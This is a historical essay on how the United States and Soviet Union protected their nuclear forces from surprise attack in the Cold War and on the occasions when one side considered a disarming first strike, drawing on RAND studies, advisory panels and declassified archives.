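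The date of a weapon's first test is a poor guide to when it became a real danger. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile before the United States did, but four years later it had only a handful ready to fire. For the hydrogen bomb, even the date of the first test depends on which test counts. The Soviet device of August 1953 drew only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955.

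### Bombers on the ground

For most of the 1950s, American retaliation depended on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for advice on where to base them. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), by Wohlstetter and three colleagues, compared bases near the Soviet Union, bases farther back, and two ways of flying from the United States, refuelling either in the air or on the ground overseas. It favoured keeping the bombers at home and having them stop overseas only briefly for fuel.

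Wohlstetter later explained that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on a base near its territory as on one in America, and that the nearer base would have much less warning. In the early 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many of its bombers home and use the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling. Longer-range aircraft were not the reason, since the early B-52 could fly about as far as the older B-36. In 1955 the Killian panel, a group of scientists advising President Eisenhower, told the National Security Council that the bombers should ultimately operate from the United States. A panel member said this was consistent with what the Air Force was already doing.

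A second study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), known as R-290, extended the analysis to bases inside the United States and to the missiles expected in the 1960s. It used official estimates of Soviet strength or lower figures, and made generous assumptions about American defences. Engineers, meteorologists and Air Force officers then worked through many possible attacks on maps, allowing for winds, routes and navigational errors.

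In one attack scenario set in 1956, 148 Soviet bombers cross the radar boundary at night, at about 1,000 feet, where coverage is poor. Two thirds of them are copies of the wartime American B-29, and many of the crews plan to escape to Mexico or to waiting submarines. Three to eight bombers head for each target. After breakdowns, errors and losses, 102 bombs explode on target. SAC is expected to lose 95 per cent of its aircraft and about 90 per cent of its stored bombs. With four hours' warning, most of the aircraft would get away, but at most 12 per cent would be ready to fight, and a second wave could attack the airfields where the others had landed.

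The force planned for 1961 would do little better. If 300 long-range bombers flew round the end of the northern radar line, slightly more than 30 per cent of SAC's bombers and tankers would survive without an alert, and only a few per cent would take off ready for combat. An attack with 250 intercontinental missiles would damage about 70 per cent of the force, even if fewer than half of the missiles worked and half of those that did landed more than five nautical miles off target. The Air Force planned to have 120 American missiles by then. If it grouped them in three unsheltered complexes, 24 Soviet missiles could destroy about 80 per cent of them.

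RAND recommended about fifty measures, including more radar to the south, quicker decisions, alternative airfields, and shelters for aircraft and crews. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Starting work on the items that would take longest to develop was urgent and required less than $60 million immediately.

These calculations concerned a kind of war that nobody had fought, and they assumed that the Soviet air force would carry out an enormous operation competently at the first attempt. They don't show that Soviet leaders had such a plan. But the results were bad across many variants, and SAC was clearly vulnerable because it had put a great many aircraft, none of them able to withstand much blast, in very few places.

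Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that a retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets even if they are sheltered. A weapon could do well at one of these and fail at another. He thought missile submarines had a good chance of surviving, for example, but that orders might not reach them. Spreading bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because a missile that cost $16 million could destroy a squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. After allowing for inaccurate and faulty missiles, he put the cost-exchange ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour, meaning that each dollar the attacker spent could neutralise at least ten dollars of the other side's spending.

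### The Killian and Gaither timetables

While RAND worked on bases, a panel of Eisenhower's science advisers drew up a timetable of how the military balance would shift. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the panel, which reported in February 1955. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998) summarises the timetable. The panel judged that the United States already had an offensive advantage but was open to surprise attack. From 1956 until 1958, or perhaps a few years longer, its advantage would be very great, and it would come out of a nuclear war badly damaged but victorious. From as early as mid-1958, an attack by either side might destroy both.

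The panel also described a worse possibility, in which the Soviet Union acquired multimegaton bombs and the means to deliver them before the United States had built adequate warning and protected its bombers. The United States would then be "in danger of surprise attack and possible defeat". This window of vulnerability could open as early as 1958, three years after the panel described it. Killian later quoted the warning back to Eisenhower in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*. The panel recommended, among other things, that the government treat the Air Force's intercontinental missile as a national effort "of highest priority", in a passage that the Air Force Historical Foundation reproduces.

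That August, Robert Sprague, a consultant to the panel, gave the National Security Council (1955) a revised estimate that the period of great American advantage would probably end closer to the end of 1958 than to 1960. The council asked the Defense Department for a briefing on SAC's vulnerability. Eisenhower wanted some long-range missiles as a threat, but not a thousand or more. According to Condit, none of the agencies that reviewed the timetable proposed any political or diplomatic action to exploit the expected years of superiority.

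The next warning, from the Security Resources Panel (1957), was blunter. The panel is better known as the Gaither committee, after its first director, H. Rowan Gaither. The government had asked it mainly about protecting civilians, but it made protecting SAC its first priority. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the panel warned that Soviet bombers could already surprise SAC when tension was low. It added that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all of SAC unless plans changed.

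To guard against a bomber attack, the panel wanted better radar, anti-aircraft missiles at SAC's bases, and perhaps 500 bombers able to take off, armed, within the available warning time. To guard against missiles, it wanted a new warning radar, take-off times of 7 to 22 minutes, wider dispersal, and shelters able to withstand blast pressure of 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. It also wanted 600 intercontinental missiles in the initial force instead of 80, and 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60. It called for hardened bases as soon as possible and faster work on Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. These measures would cost $19 billion over five years. A further programme of fallout shelters and city defences would cost $25 billion. The yearly defence budget was then $38 billion.

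Eisenhower's administration adopted parts of the programme but not much of the rest. When the National Security Council discussed the report, Killian pointed out that the Defense Department planned to have 130 intercontinental missiles by mid-1963, whereas the panel had recommended 600. Most of the recommendations soon appeared in *The Washington Post*. Vice President Nixon told the Council that he saw no particular problem in publishing the recommendations, but that releasing the timetable would be dangerous because of its effect on allies and other countries.

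### Alert, warning and hardening

The United States had begun one of its answers years before the Gaither report. In October 1953, two months after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, the government decided to build the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars along the northern edge of the continent to warn of bombers. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes the line as virtually complete by 1960. By then the government was cutting back on warning systems against bombers because it expected missiles.

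Preparing bombers to take off quickly took less time because it depended more on crews and procedures than on new technology. SAC began its ground alert in 1957 and by 1960 kept about a third of its force ready to take off within 15 minutes. Under a procedure called positive control, bombers could take off on an uncertain warning and would turn back unless they received an order to continue.

This safety was fragile. *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, a briefing that drew on intelligence from late 1958, estimated that the United States would lose about 40 bombers for each minute of indecision, and about 450 if the planned missile-warning radar failed completely. Because the bombers could survive only by taking off before the missiles arrived, the Soviet Union also had a strong reason to perfect the timing of an attack.

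Hardening looked much better. McMillan assumed a Soviet missile with a one-megaton warhead, a 60 per cent chance of working, and an even chance of landing within 3⅓ miles of its target. The explosion could destroy parked bombers or unprotected missiles up to 3½ miles away, so Soviet planners would need about five missiles for each target. A shelter built to withstand 100 pounds per square inch would survive unless the warhead landed within about ¾ of a mile. On these figures, the shelter would reduce each missile's chance of destroying its target from roughly one in three to one in fifty. McMillan put the number needed for certain destruction at almost 200. He acknowledged that his calculation held only while Soviet missiles remained inaccurate.

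The same advisers had looked at shooting down incoming missiles and concluded that the proposed Nike-Zeus system could not help protect the retaliatory force before 1964 or 1965. Killian told Eisenhower that they considered dispersal, hardening, mobility and quick reaction cheaper and more certain, and thought the services could adopt them relatively soon.

The Air Force applied the argument on a large scale with Minuteman. The missile burned solid fuel, so it could stand ready for long periods and launch almost at once. The Air Force put each one in its own silo, miles from the next, so an attacker had to aim at every missile separately. The first Minutemen went on alert in October 1962, and by 1967 there were 1,000. In the plans McMillan had shown Eisenhower, the force for early 1964 consisted of 180 Atlas and Titan missiles and nine Polaris submarines.

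### Polaris

The Navy responded by hiding its missiles at sea. Its programme officially began in December 1956, after Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a Navy conference that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, such a warhead was well beyond anything the laboratory had shown it could build. The Navy planned to have its first missiles ready in 1963 and the full system in 1965. After Sputnik, the secretary of defense moved the date for the first warheads to October 1960. The USS *George Washington* sailed with 16 armed missiles on 15 November 1960.

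Measured against 1963, the original date for a first operational missile, the Navy gained a remarkable two to three years on a programme of about seven. The Naval Submarine League uses the same date. The laboratory describes this as five years ahead of schedule, but its comparison is less fair because it sets one submarine against the date for the complete system.

Part of the gain came from adapting an existing submarine instead of building a new one. EB Landing's *On this day* (2020) describes how the shipbuilder Electric Boat lengthened the *Scorpion*, an attack submarine already under construction, by adding a section for missiles. Work on the missile, guidance, navigation and warhead went ahead at the same time. The Navy also accepted a shorter range at first, about 1,200 nautical miles for the earliest Polaris instead of the intended 1,500.

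Rear Admiral William Raborn ran the programme from a special office, whose planners devised a scheduling method called PERT to keep track of the contractors. All Hands' *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (1960) gave the office and PERT much of the credit for the programme's speed. *All Hands* was the Navy's own magazine, so its praise deserves some caution. The reused hull and the lower range also explain a good deal of that speed.

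Eisenhower (1960), in *Statement by the President on the Entrance Into Sea Duty*, said the Polaris submarines' power and "relative invulnerability" would make a surprise attack suicidal. The Navy began patrols before it had proved the whole system. It first fired a Polaris with a live warhead from a submerged submarine, the *Ethan Allen*, in May 1962. By 1967, it had forty-one missile submarines in service.

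### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet leaders started further behind, with no atomic bombs, no production of jet engines and only an infant electronics industry in 1946, according to the Security Resources Panel. Their first answer to SAC was to prepare to shoot down its bombers. By 1957, the Americans estimated, they had 10,000 jet fighters, 4,000 radars and a large force of anti-aircraft missiles. They had done less to protect their own bombers, and the panel thought a surprise attack during a period of low tension would catch them as unprepared as the Americans.

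The panel also noticed that the Soviet Union was building few long-range bombers, and judged that it was probably taking a calculated risk while it shifted its effort to missiles. The first of these, the R-7, was a poor retaliatory weapon because it stood on an enormous open launch pad and needed hours of preparation, including loading liquid oxygen. The Soviet Union deployed very few. Its successor, the R-16, entered service in 1961 and used storable fuel. Engineers later put some R-16s in silos, but they built the silos in groups of three, close enough together for one warhead to threaten the whole group.

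The Soviet Union first gave its missiles adequate protection in 1966, when it began to deploy the UR-100 and R-36 in separate silos. By about 1970 it had more than a thousand missiles in silos.

Soviet submarines followed a similar course. One launched a ballistic missile in September 1955, five years before *George Washington* sailed, but the early boats had to surface to fire. They carried only two or three missiles, whose short range would have forced them to approach a well-defended coast. The first class comparable to the American Polaris submarines entered service in 1967. NATO called it the Yankee class, and each boat could fire its 16 missiles from under water. Patrols off the American coasts became regular around the end of the decade. In the early 1970s a new class with much longer-range missiles could stay nearer home, where American forces would find the boats harder to hunt.

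The Soviet Union took about eight years from Minuteman's first alert to build a force with both dispersed silos and regular patrols. The United States had answered the Soviet missile in three to five years. The Soviet Union also faced hundreds of missiles while it built this force, compared with the handful the United States had faced, so Soviet forces were exposed for part of the 1960s.

### Theory, service rivalry and the missile gap

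Deterrence theory was one of several forces behind the American response. Its clearest contribution was Wohlstetter's insistence on counting what would survive an attack. RAND observed that the United States usually reacted to a new Soviet weapon with a crash programme to build a similar weapon or more of an existing one. Following that habit, the Air Force might have bought more bombers and parked them on the same bases. The recall of bombers from overseas is the best example of analysis affecting the result, because overseas bases had the obvious attraction of being near the target and the recall did not depend on any new aircraft.

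The government did not always follow the theorists' advice. It sent Thor and Jupiter intermediate-range missiles to Europe, largely to reassure allies, although Wohlstetter had argued that they would be dangerously exposed there. The Gaither committee mixed the two ways of thinking. It asked for shelters and alert aircraft, which would survive an attack, and for hundreds of extra missiles to match the force it expected the Soviet Union to build.

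Polaris owed much to the Navy's wish for a nuclear role of its own. The Navy had begun the programme about two years before *The Delicate Balance of Terror* appeared, and RAND, which worked for the Air Force, had mixed feelings about it. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) called Polaris extremely promising but warned that an enemy might track moving launchers or destroy them after their first shot revealed their position. They also criticised "minimum deterrence", the idea that a small, protected force was enough, which they said was especially popular in the other services. Their argument was serious, but it also suited their sponsor, the Air Force, which they expected to keep the major role in preparing for general war.

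They also recommended protected command centres and communications, and locks that would stop crews from firing without a code from a responsible command. Wainstein and colleagues found that most of the pressure to improve warning and command systems between 1954 and 1960 also came from the services and their operational commands. Two services competed for the same mission, and the country ended up with missiles both in silos and at sea without anyone having designed the triad as a whole.

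Much of the urgency came from bad intelligence. As McMillan told Eisenhower, an estimate of August 1958 held that the Soviet Union could begin deploying intercontinental missiles in 1959 and have 100 a year later and 500 a year after that. A supplement in November pushed the dates back by about a year. The expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. As president, he sped up Polaris and Minuteman early in 1961. That September, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

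The case for protecting SAC did not depend on the missile gap, since RAND's hypothetical 1956 raid used 148 bombers and no missiles. But the overestimate of Soviet missiles helps explain the speed and scale of the American response. Had American officials known in 1958 how few missiles the Soviet Union would build, Polaris and Minuteman would probably have arrived later and in smaller numbers. The overestimate made the American ability to retaliate more secure, and it also put more pressure on Soviet forces than they had yet prepared for.

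### Small steps or fast answers?

Much of the American record is consistent with weapons advancing in small steps and the government using the time well. The Killian panel described the danger from missiles two and a half years before the first Soviet test, and RAND was studying shelters against them in 1956. Even after a successful test, each side needed years to build enough missiles to threaten the other's whole force. Meanwhile, a government could put aircraft on alert within months, convert a submarine in about three years, and dig silos in four or five.

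The same chronology also supports a different interpretation, that progress was fast and the two countries survived because they responded fast. Fission bombs, hydrogen bombs, jet bombers, intercontinental missiles and missile submarines all arrived within about fifteen years of 1945. The hydrogen bomb made a whole base vulnerable to one inaccurate weapon, and the missile cut warning time from hours to minutes. In 1958 Wohlstetter described the technology as changing "with fantastic speed".

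Officials generally knew what kind of weapon was coming but were much worse at judging when it would arrive and in what numbers, the facts that determine whether a response will be ready. RAND listed the Soviet atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb, advanced jet engines and long-range Bear bomber among a "succession of surprises" and noted that past intelligence had understated Soviet progress. Within three years, estimates of Soviet missiles were far too high.

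The second reading fits the dates better. "Small steps" fairly describes how slowly arsenals grew, but it is misleading about the inventions themselves. The early 1970s were partly different. Multiple warheads were a modification of existing missiles, yet the superpowers failed to ban them and took longer to answer them than to answer the missile itself. A modest technical change could evidently be harder to deal with than a spectacular one if it undermined protection that a rival had just finished building.

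The United States answered in time partly because the Soviet Union chose to build its first missiles much more slowly than American officials feared. If the Soviet Union had deployed 500 missiles by the middle of 1961, as the higher estimate allowed, the United States would have met them with a few Polaris submarines, an unfinished warning system and no Minutemen. McMillan projected that the number of surviving American bombers would be lowest that year. The Soviet Union got no such delay from the United States and did not have a well-protected force until about 1970.

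## The archives: periods when one side could nearly disarm the other

If the Soviet Union had no well-protected force until about 1970, an American first strike might have left it little to retaliate with for about twenty-five years. For much of that time, American officials knew they were ahead, and a few argued for attacking. In the 1960s both superpowers also considered destroying China's nuclear programme, and the US Navy learned to follow Soviet missile submarines. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that neither side could ever have disarmed the other.

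### The American monopoly

Between August 1945 and August 1949, no country could have used nuclear weapons to answer an American attack. This advantage was limited because the United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe while American bombers were dropping them.

American planners expected a long war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes their first plan, Pincher, drafted in 1946. Bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to attack Soviet industry while the Navy protected the sea lanes and the United States mobilised for an invasion. In 1949 the Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might also unite the population and make it more willing to fight.

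Some officers still wanted to strike first. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini advised the government to revise its definition of aggression so that American forces could attack before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed the paragraphs containing this advice when they sent the report to President Truman, to make sure he considered them. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, held that an enemy who built a force to destroy America had already committed an act of war.

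In 1950, after the first Soviet test, Anderson recommended preventive war to an interviewer, and the Air Force chief of staff relieved him of his post. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, told a Boston audience that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace," but neither man changed government policy.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile distrusts this as evidence because he thinks Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into years when planners thought mainly about winning. Truman's actions at the time are better evidence. His most senior military advisers formally proposed that he consider striking first, and he did not adopt the proposal.

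### A wasting asset

The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly but not the American lead. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, judged that the United States could probably still deliver a powerful blow and go on to win a long war. It also estimated that within four years a Soviet surprise attack could seriously damage vital American centres.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this shrinking lead a "wasting asset". Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that *NSC 68* was more aggressive than its reputation suggests. It sought a military advantage so large that the United States could push Soviet power back without fighting. Paul Nitze, who drafted most of it, later said the strategy meant taking greater risks of general war. The strategy would have used the American lead while it lasted, though not through preventive war, since the paper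 proposed to change the situation by "means short of war". The government never carried it out. Rearmament took two years to change the balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office.

In 1953, the National Security Council's *Summary Evaluation of the Net Capability of the USSR* estimated how much damage the Soviet Union could do in return. It credited the Soviet Union with 120 atomic bombs and about 1,000 medium bombers, which could reach most of the United States only on one-way flights. American defences would shoot down about 7 per cent of them. At worst, a Soviet surprise attack would cause 9 million American casualties in 1953 or 12.5 million in 1955, about half of them deaths. The attack would also destroy or badly damage 24 per cent of the American bombers that carried atomic bombs in 1953, or 30 per cent in 1955.

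These losses assumed that the Soviet Union struck first and without warning. If the United States had struck first, fewer Soviet bombers would have been left to take off. The estimate of bomber losses looks optimistic beside RAND's estimate three years later, but RAND assumed that the attackers would concentrate on the airfields. Either way, an American president in 1953 or 1954 could reasonably have expected his country to survive a nuclear war that it started.

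At a National Security Council meeting in November 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked how the United States could stop the Soviet Union from reaching nuclear parity without going to war (National Security Council, 1954). He said that nothing done on the edges of Soviet territory would be enough. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the Chiefs could guarantee a successful outcome only until the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. He expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States merely reacted to events.

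Radford had set out most of the argument for preventive war, but he proposed no attack. When the others pressed him for specific actions, he talked about Indochina and French North Africa. President Eisenhower impatiently asked exactly how American policy was supposed to become more dynamic. By the end of the year, according to Trachtenberg, the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy. A later National Security Council policy paper ruled out preventive war against the Soviet Union or China as unacceptable to the United States and its main allies.

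### The first-strike study of 1961

The closest real case of a mature missile force facing a rival with vulnerable bombers and few missiles came in 1961. The United States had more than 1,200 long-range bombers and 189 ballistic missiles in service or due within months. The Soviet Union kept its bombers on at most 46 home bases and, according to a new American estimate that September, had no more than 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The two governments were also in a crisis over West Berlin. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded a settlement by December.

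SIOP-62 was the only American plan for general war. It covered 1,077 aim points in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, whether or not China had joined the war. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the plan's estimated death toll included 104 million Chinese.

In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, asked whether a massive nuclear attack was a sensible next step if Soviet forces beat back three Western divisions on the way to Berlin. He pointed out that an attack that large would alert the Soviet Union and make retaliation inevitable. He wanted a plan for a small first strike aimed only at the weapons that could reach America.

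Kaysen's list had 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases on the way to the United States, and two points at each of eight missile sites. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Twenty-one of these were near enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. He assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would fail on the way and raised the number to 55. They would cross the Soviet frontier at many places and at low altitude, where American intelligence thought Soviet air defences had little effect. All the first bombs would fall within 15 minutes.

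Soviet deaths from the initial raid might be under a million. The United States would hold back most of its force and warn Khrushchev that it would strike Soviet cities if he struck American ones.

Kaysen thought there was a fair chance of substantial success, but he listed many ways the raid could fail. There might be more than eight missile sites, and the Air Force could target only four of them at the time. Some Soviet bombers might be at other airfields or already in the air, and missile submarines might be at sea. He called his allowance for lost aircraft "quite arbitrary". The first wave would not target the missiles that threatened Europe, and he suggested attacking them straight afterwards or deterring the Soviet Union from using them.

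Even a very successful attack would have left the Soviet Union with a great deal of explosive power. Under one typical set of assumptions, Kaysen put the Soviet long-range force at 1,644 megatons, more than three quarters of it on bombers. Destroying nine tenths of that would still have left about 160 megatons. He estimated that only a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because a small number of large weapons could practically wipe out New York and Chicago. He assumed that each Soviet intercontinental missile carried seven megatons, so one or two surviving missiles might have been enough to kill that many.

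*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) shows that the idea reached President Kennedy. General Maxwell Taylor, his military adviser, gave him a summary on 19 September, and the same day questions went to the Joint Chiefs about a limited first strike, false alarms, and ways to spare China and Soviet cities. The next day General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told Kennedy that he doubted the new estimate of about 20 Soviet missile pads. He said that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should locate the key Soviet weapons and strike first. Kennedy made no recorded reply to this, but he asked how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles.

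Soviet crews on routine standby might need up to three hours to launch, but crews on alert with fuelled missiles needed only five to ten minutes. A surprise attack was therefore most likely to catch the missiles on the ground in quiet times, when no president would have had a reason to attack, and least likely to do so in the kind of crisis Kaysen was planning for.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 and did not take up Kaysen's proposal. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later, in a speech Kennedy had approved, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric implied that the United States knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. He said that any Soviet move that brought American retaliation would be an act of self-destruction. Kennedy's government thus used its new knowledge to warn Khrushchev, and in doing so let him know,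 a year before the Cuban missile crisis, that his weakness was no longer secret.

American officials also saw weaknesses on their own side. The 1960 *Evaluation of Strategic Offensive Weapons Systems*, by the Pentagon analysis group WSEG, found that Polaris submarines would be hard to destroy but the national command would not. The president might have 15 minutes' warning of an attack by intercontinental missiles and none of an attack from submarines. A small salvo, perhaps too small for the planned warning radar to detect, could destroy the few protected command posts. One reason Lemnitzer gave for resisting more flexible plans was that forces that might not survive an attack had to be used quickly.

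### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee and the missing missile force

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated the results of nuclear war for the National Security Council. Its Study 2009 provided the target list for SIOP-62. According to Kaysen, the subcommittee objected that attacking only military targets would leave the Soviet and Chinese war economies working. It was thus pushing American planning away from a pure disarming strike before Kaysen wrote his memorandum.

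The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on the prospects of a nuclear war. The magazine interpreted the record as showing that some Air Force and CIA leaders believed the American lead in missiles might be large enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. If so, their forecast was wrong. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson, who directed the subcommittee's staff, told Kennedy that even after an American first strike the surviving Soviet weapons would do unacceptable damage. Kennedy asked whether this meant a nuclear stalemate, and Johnson said it did.

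A year later, the Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) compared ways of limiting the harm to Americans in the 1970s, such as fallout shelters, missile defences and attacks on Soviet silos. Its question was how many people the United States could save if the Soviet Union made a determined effort to kill them, which assumes that some of the retaliation would get through.

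The thought experiment gives the United States a fully developed missile force early, but the actual American advantage in 1961 did not include one. Kaysen thought intercontinental missiles would in principle be ideal for a disarming strike, because they were fast and arrived on a predictable schedule. But the American ones were unreliable and of uncertain accuracy, so he had to design the raid around bombers. By the end of 1963 the United States had several hundred Minuteman missiles, but the Soviet Union had about a hundred intercontinental missiles of its own.

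If the United States had had its 1964 missile force in September 1961, the attack would have taken about half an hour and needed no aircraft to slip past Soviet radar. The unlocated sites, the submarines and the threat to Europe would have remained, but Kennedy would have had a much better plan. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the archives that the pace of development mattered.

### Talk of attacking China

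China tested its first bomb in October 1964. For many years its force was small and short-ranged, and it had no missile that could reach all of the United States until the early 1980s. Either superpower could have done enormous damage to China while suffering a tiny fraction of the damage it would have suffered in a war with the other.

Kennedy wanted to act before China tested a bomb. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, sound out Khrushchev on whether the Soviet Union would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued against an attack. He doubted that the United States had found all the important installations, thought an attack would only delay the programme, and expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance too little to justify the political damage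 of attacking. That September President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a weapon than make an unprovoked attack alone.

The Soviet Union came closer in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. China already had perhaps a few dozen nuclear weapons, and some of its aircraft and missiles could have hit cities in the Soviet Far East.

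China agreed to border talks that autumn, and no attack came. It is hard to tell whether Soviet leaders ever meant to carry one out, because a government that wants to frighten its neighbour has good reason to let such questions leak. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject the claim, made by advocates of nuclear superiority, that the 1969 crisis proves the stronger side can coerce the weaker. They argue that in this and other crises, leaders found superiority irrelevant at best and at worst a source of dangerous pressure.

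The China cases show that a small arsenal can go unattacked even if it isn't secure by the standards of Cold War strategists. Chinese forces in 1969 were much weaker relative to Soviet forces than Soviet forces had been relative to American ones in 1961.

### Following Soviet submarines

The nuclear stalemate was less settled than it looked once the Soviet Union had missiles both in silos and at sea, because its submarines were easier to find than their crews supposed. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green had found periods between the 1960s and the 1980s when the US Navy was better at tracking them than most people realised. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass through narrow waters, most famously the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

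The search for a submarine began before it reached those waters. The Submarine Force Museum describes one operation in which Norwegian intelligence and American satellites warned that a Yankee-class missile submarine was about to leave its base in the Soviet far north. A line of listening devices on the seabed, part of a network called SOSUS, picked it up as it rounded Norway. On 17 March 1978 the USS *Batfish*, an attack submarine towing a 1,100-foot string of underwater microphones, intercepted the Soviet submarine in the Norwegian Sea. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, the *Batfish* travelled more than 10,000 miles following it and, as far as anyone knows, was never noticed.

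According to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part III*, in a war the trailing submarine would have tried to sink its target as it released its first missiles, or under some proposals as soon as the missile hatches opened. That might have saved many American cities, but it would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. To do that, an attacker needed to catch every submarine at sea and destroy the silos, and Winter-Levy says the Navy was never close to that. The *Batfish* had followed only one boat, and the newer Soviet submarines had less need to come within reach because their missiles had a longer range.

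Even top-secret Navy documents did not mention the trailing operations until the late 1970s, according to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part I*. Soviet leaders eventually learned of them from spies in the US Navy. Until then they had no particular reason to panic about their submarines or to hurry to make them quieter. A vulnerability can evidently last for years if the exposed side does not know about it. Soviet missiles on land kept this weakness at sea from being decisive.

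### Why nobody attacked

Doubt that an attack would find every weapon explains the decisions of 1961 and 1964 fairly well. Kaysen could not say how many missile sites there were, and Robert Johnson had the same worry about Chinese installations. This doubt does not explain restraint in the monopoly years, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to miss. If doubt was the main restraint, a future leader with much better sensors would be more likely to attack, though perhaps not as likely as the quality of the sensors would suggest. A president could not test the sensors' results with a trial attack, and Lalwani asked whether a president would simply believe an AI system that was supposed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

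Western Europe was within reach of Soviet retaliation throughout the American lead. In the 1940s the threat came from the Soviet army, and by 1961 from medium-range missiles and bombers as well. An American president could have protected New York and still lost London and Paris. If this explains American restraint, a country with a technological lead should not be tempted to attack a rival that is close to its allies, unless the lead also protects them. Japan and South Korea are American allies close to China. A leader who cared little about allies, or had none within range, would not be restrained in this way.

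There is fairly good evidence that moral and political norms mattered, because they constrained even people who disliked them. *Candor And Korea* describes how Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to break down the taboo on atomic weapons in 1953 but accepted that world opinion was an obstacle. That December, Dulles (1953) recorded a British warning that an immediate atomic response to an attack would disgust most of the world. Norms also helped keep preventive war from becoming official policy under Truman.

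Yet norms did not stop staff from planning. In a June 1963 speech quoted in Bacevich's *Tailors to the Emperor*, Kennedy said that the United States "will never start a war". Less than two years earlier, he had asked his generals about a first strike. If norms were the main restraint, a larger lead should make little difference, as long as the side that is ahead sees an attack as aggression. But Anderson and the Bikini board had already shown how to argue that an attack would be self-defence.

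The United States did not want to occupy the Soviet Union, even after a victory. Trachtenberg argues that each superpower, whatever it said in public, had no intention of risking war to free or conquer the other's half of Europe. On this view, a lead is dangerous if the government that holds it wants territory or worldwide control, and fairly harmless otherwise. *NSC 68* is a reason not to rely too much on this view, because it sets out large ambitions, and what held the United States back was mainly a lack of means and time.

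A related reason may come from formal models, in which a declining power has most to fear from a rival who will later be able to win with few losses. By 1961 American leaders had Polaris at sea and Minuteman on the way, so they could expect a stalemate rather than defeat. Radford's gloomier forecast in 1954 gave a better reason for preventive war, which helps explain why the argument was livelier then. A future leader who expected to be disarmed unless he struck first would have a motive that Kennedy did not.

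Individual character also mattered. Power advised striking first in some circumstances, and Kennedy did not. Preble and Ruiz object to treating crises as interchangeable data points, because each depended on particular people and their mistakes. If they are right, the record gives little basis for predicting what the next leader would do, except that a lead lasting through several governments will be held by more kinds of leaders.

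Almost every American decision involved an exposed Europe, a cautious president and the same norms, so we can't tell from these cases which of them were necessary to the result. *Rethinking the Bomb (2019)* argues more broadly that neither theories nor histories have fully explained important American choices about nuclear weapons. Better technology would mainly weaken the first restraint, doubt about finding the weapons. It would weaken the second, Europe's exposure, only if it also protected allies, and it would leave the others roughly unchanged.

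### How long the windows lasted

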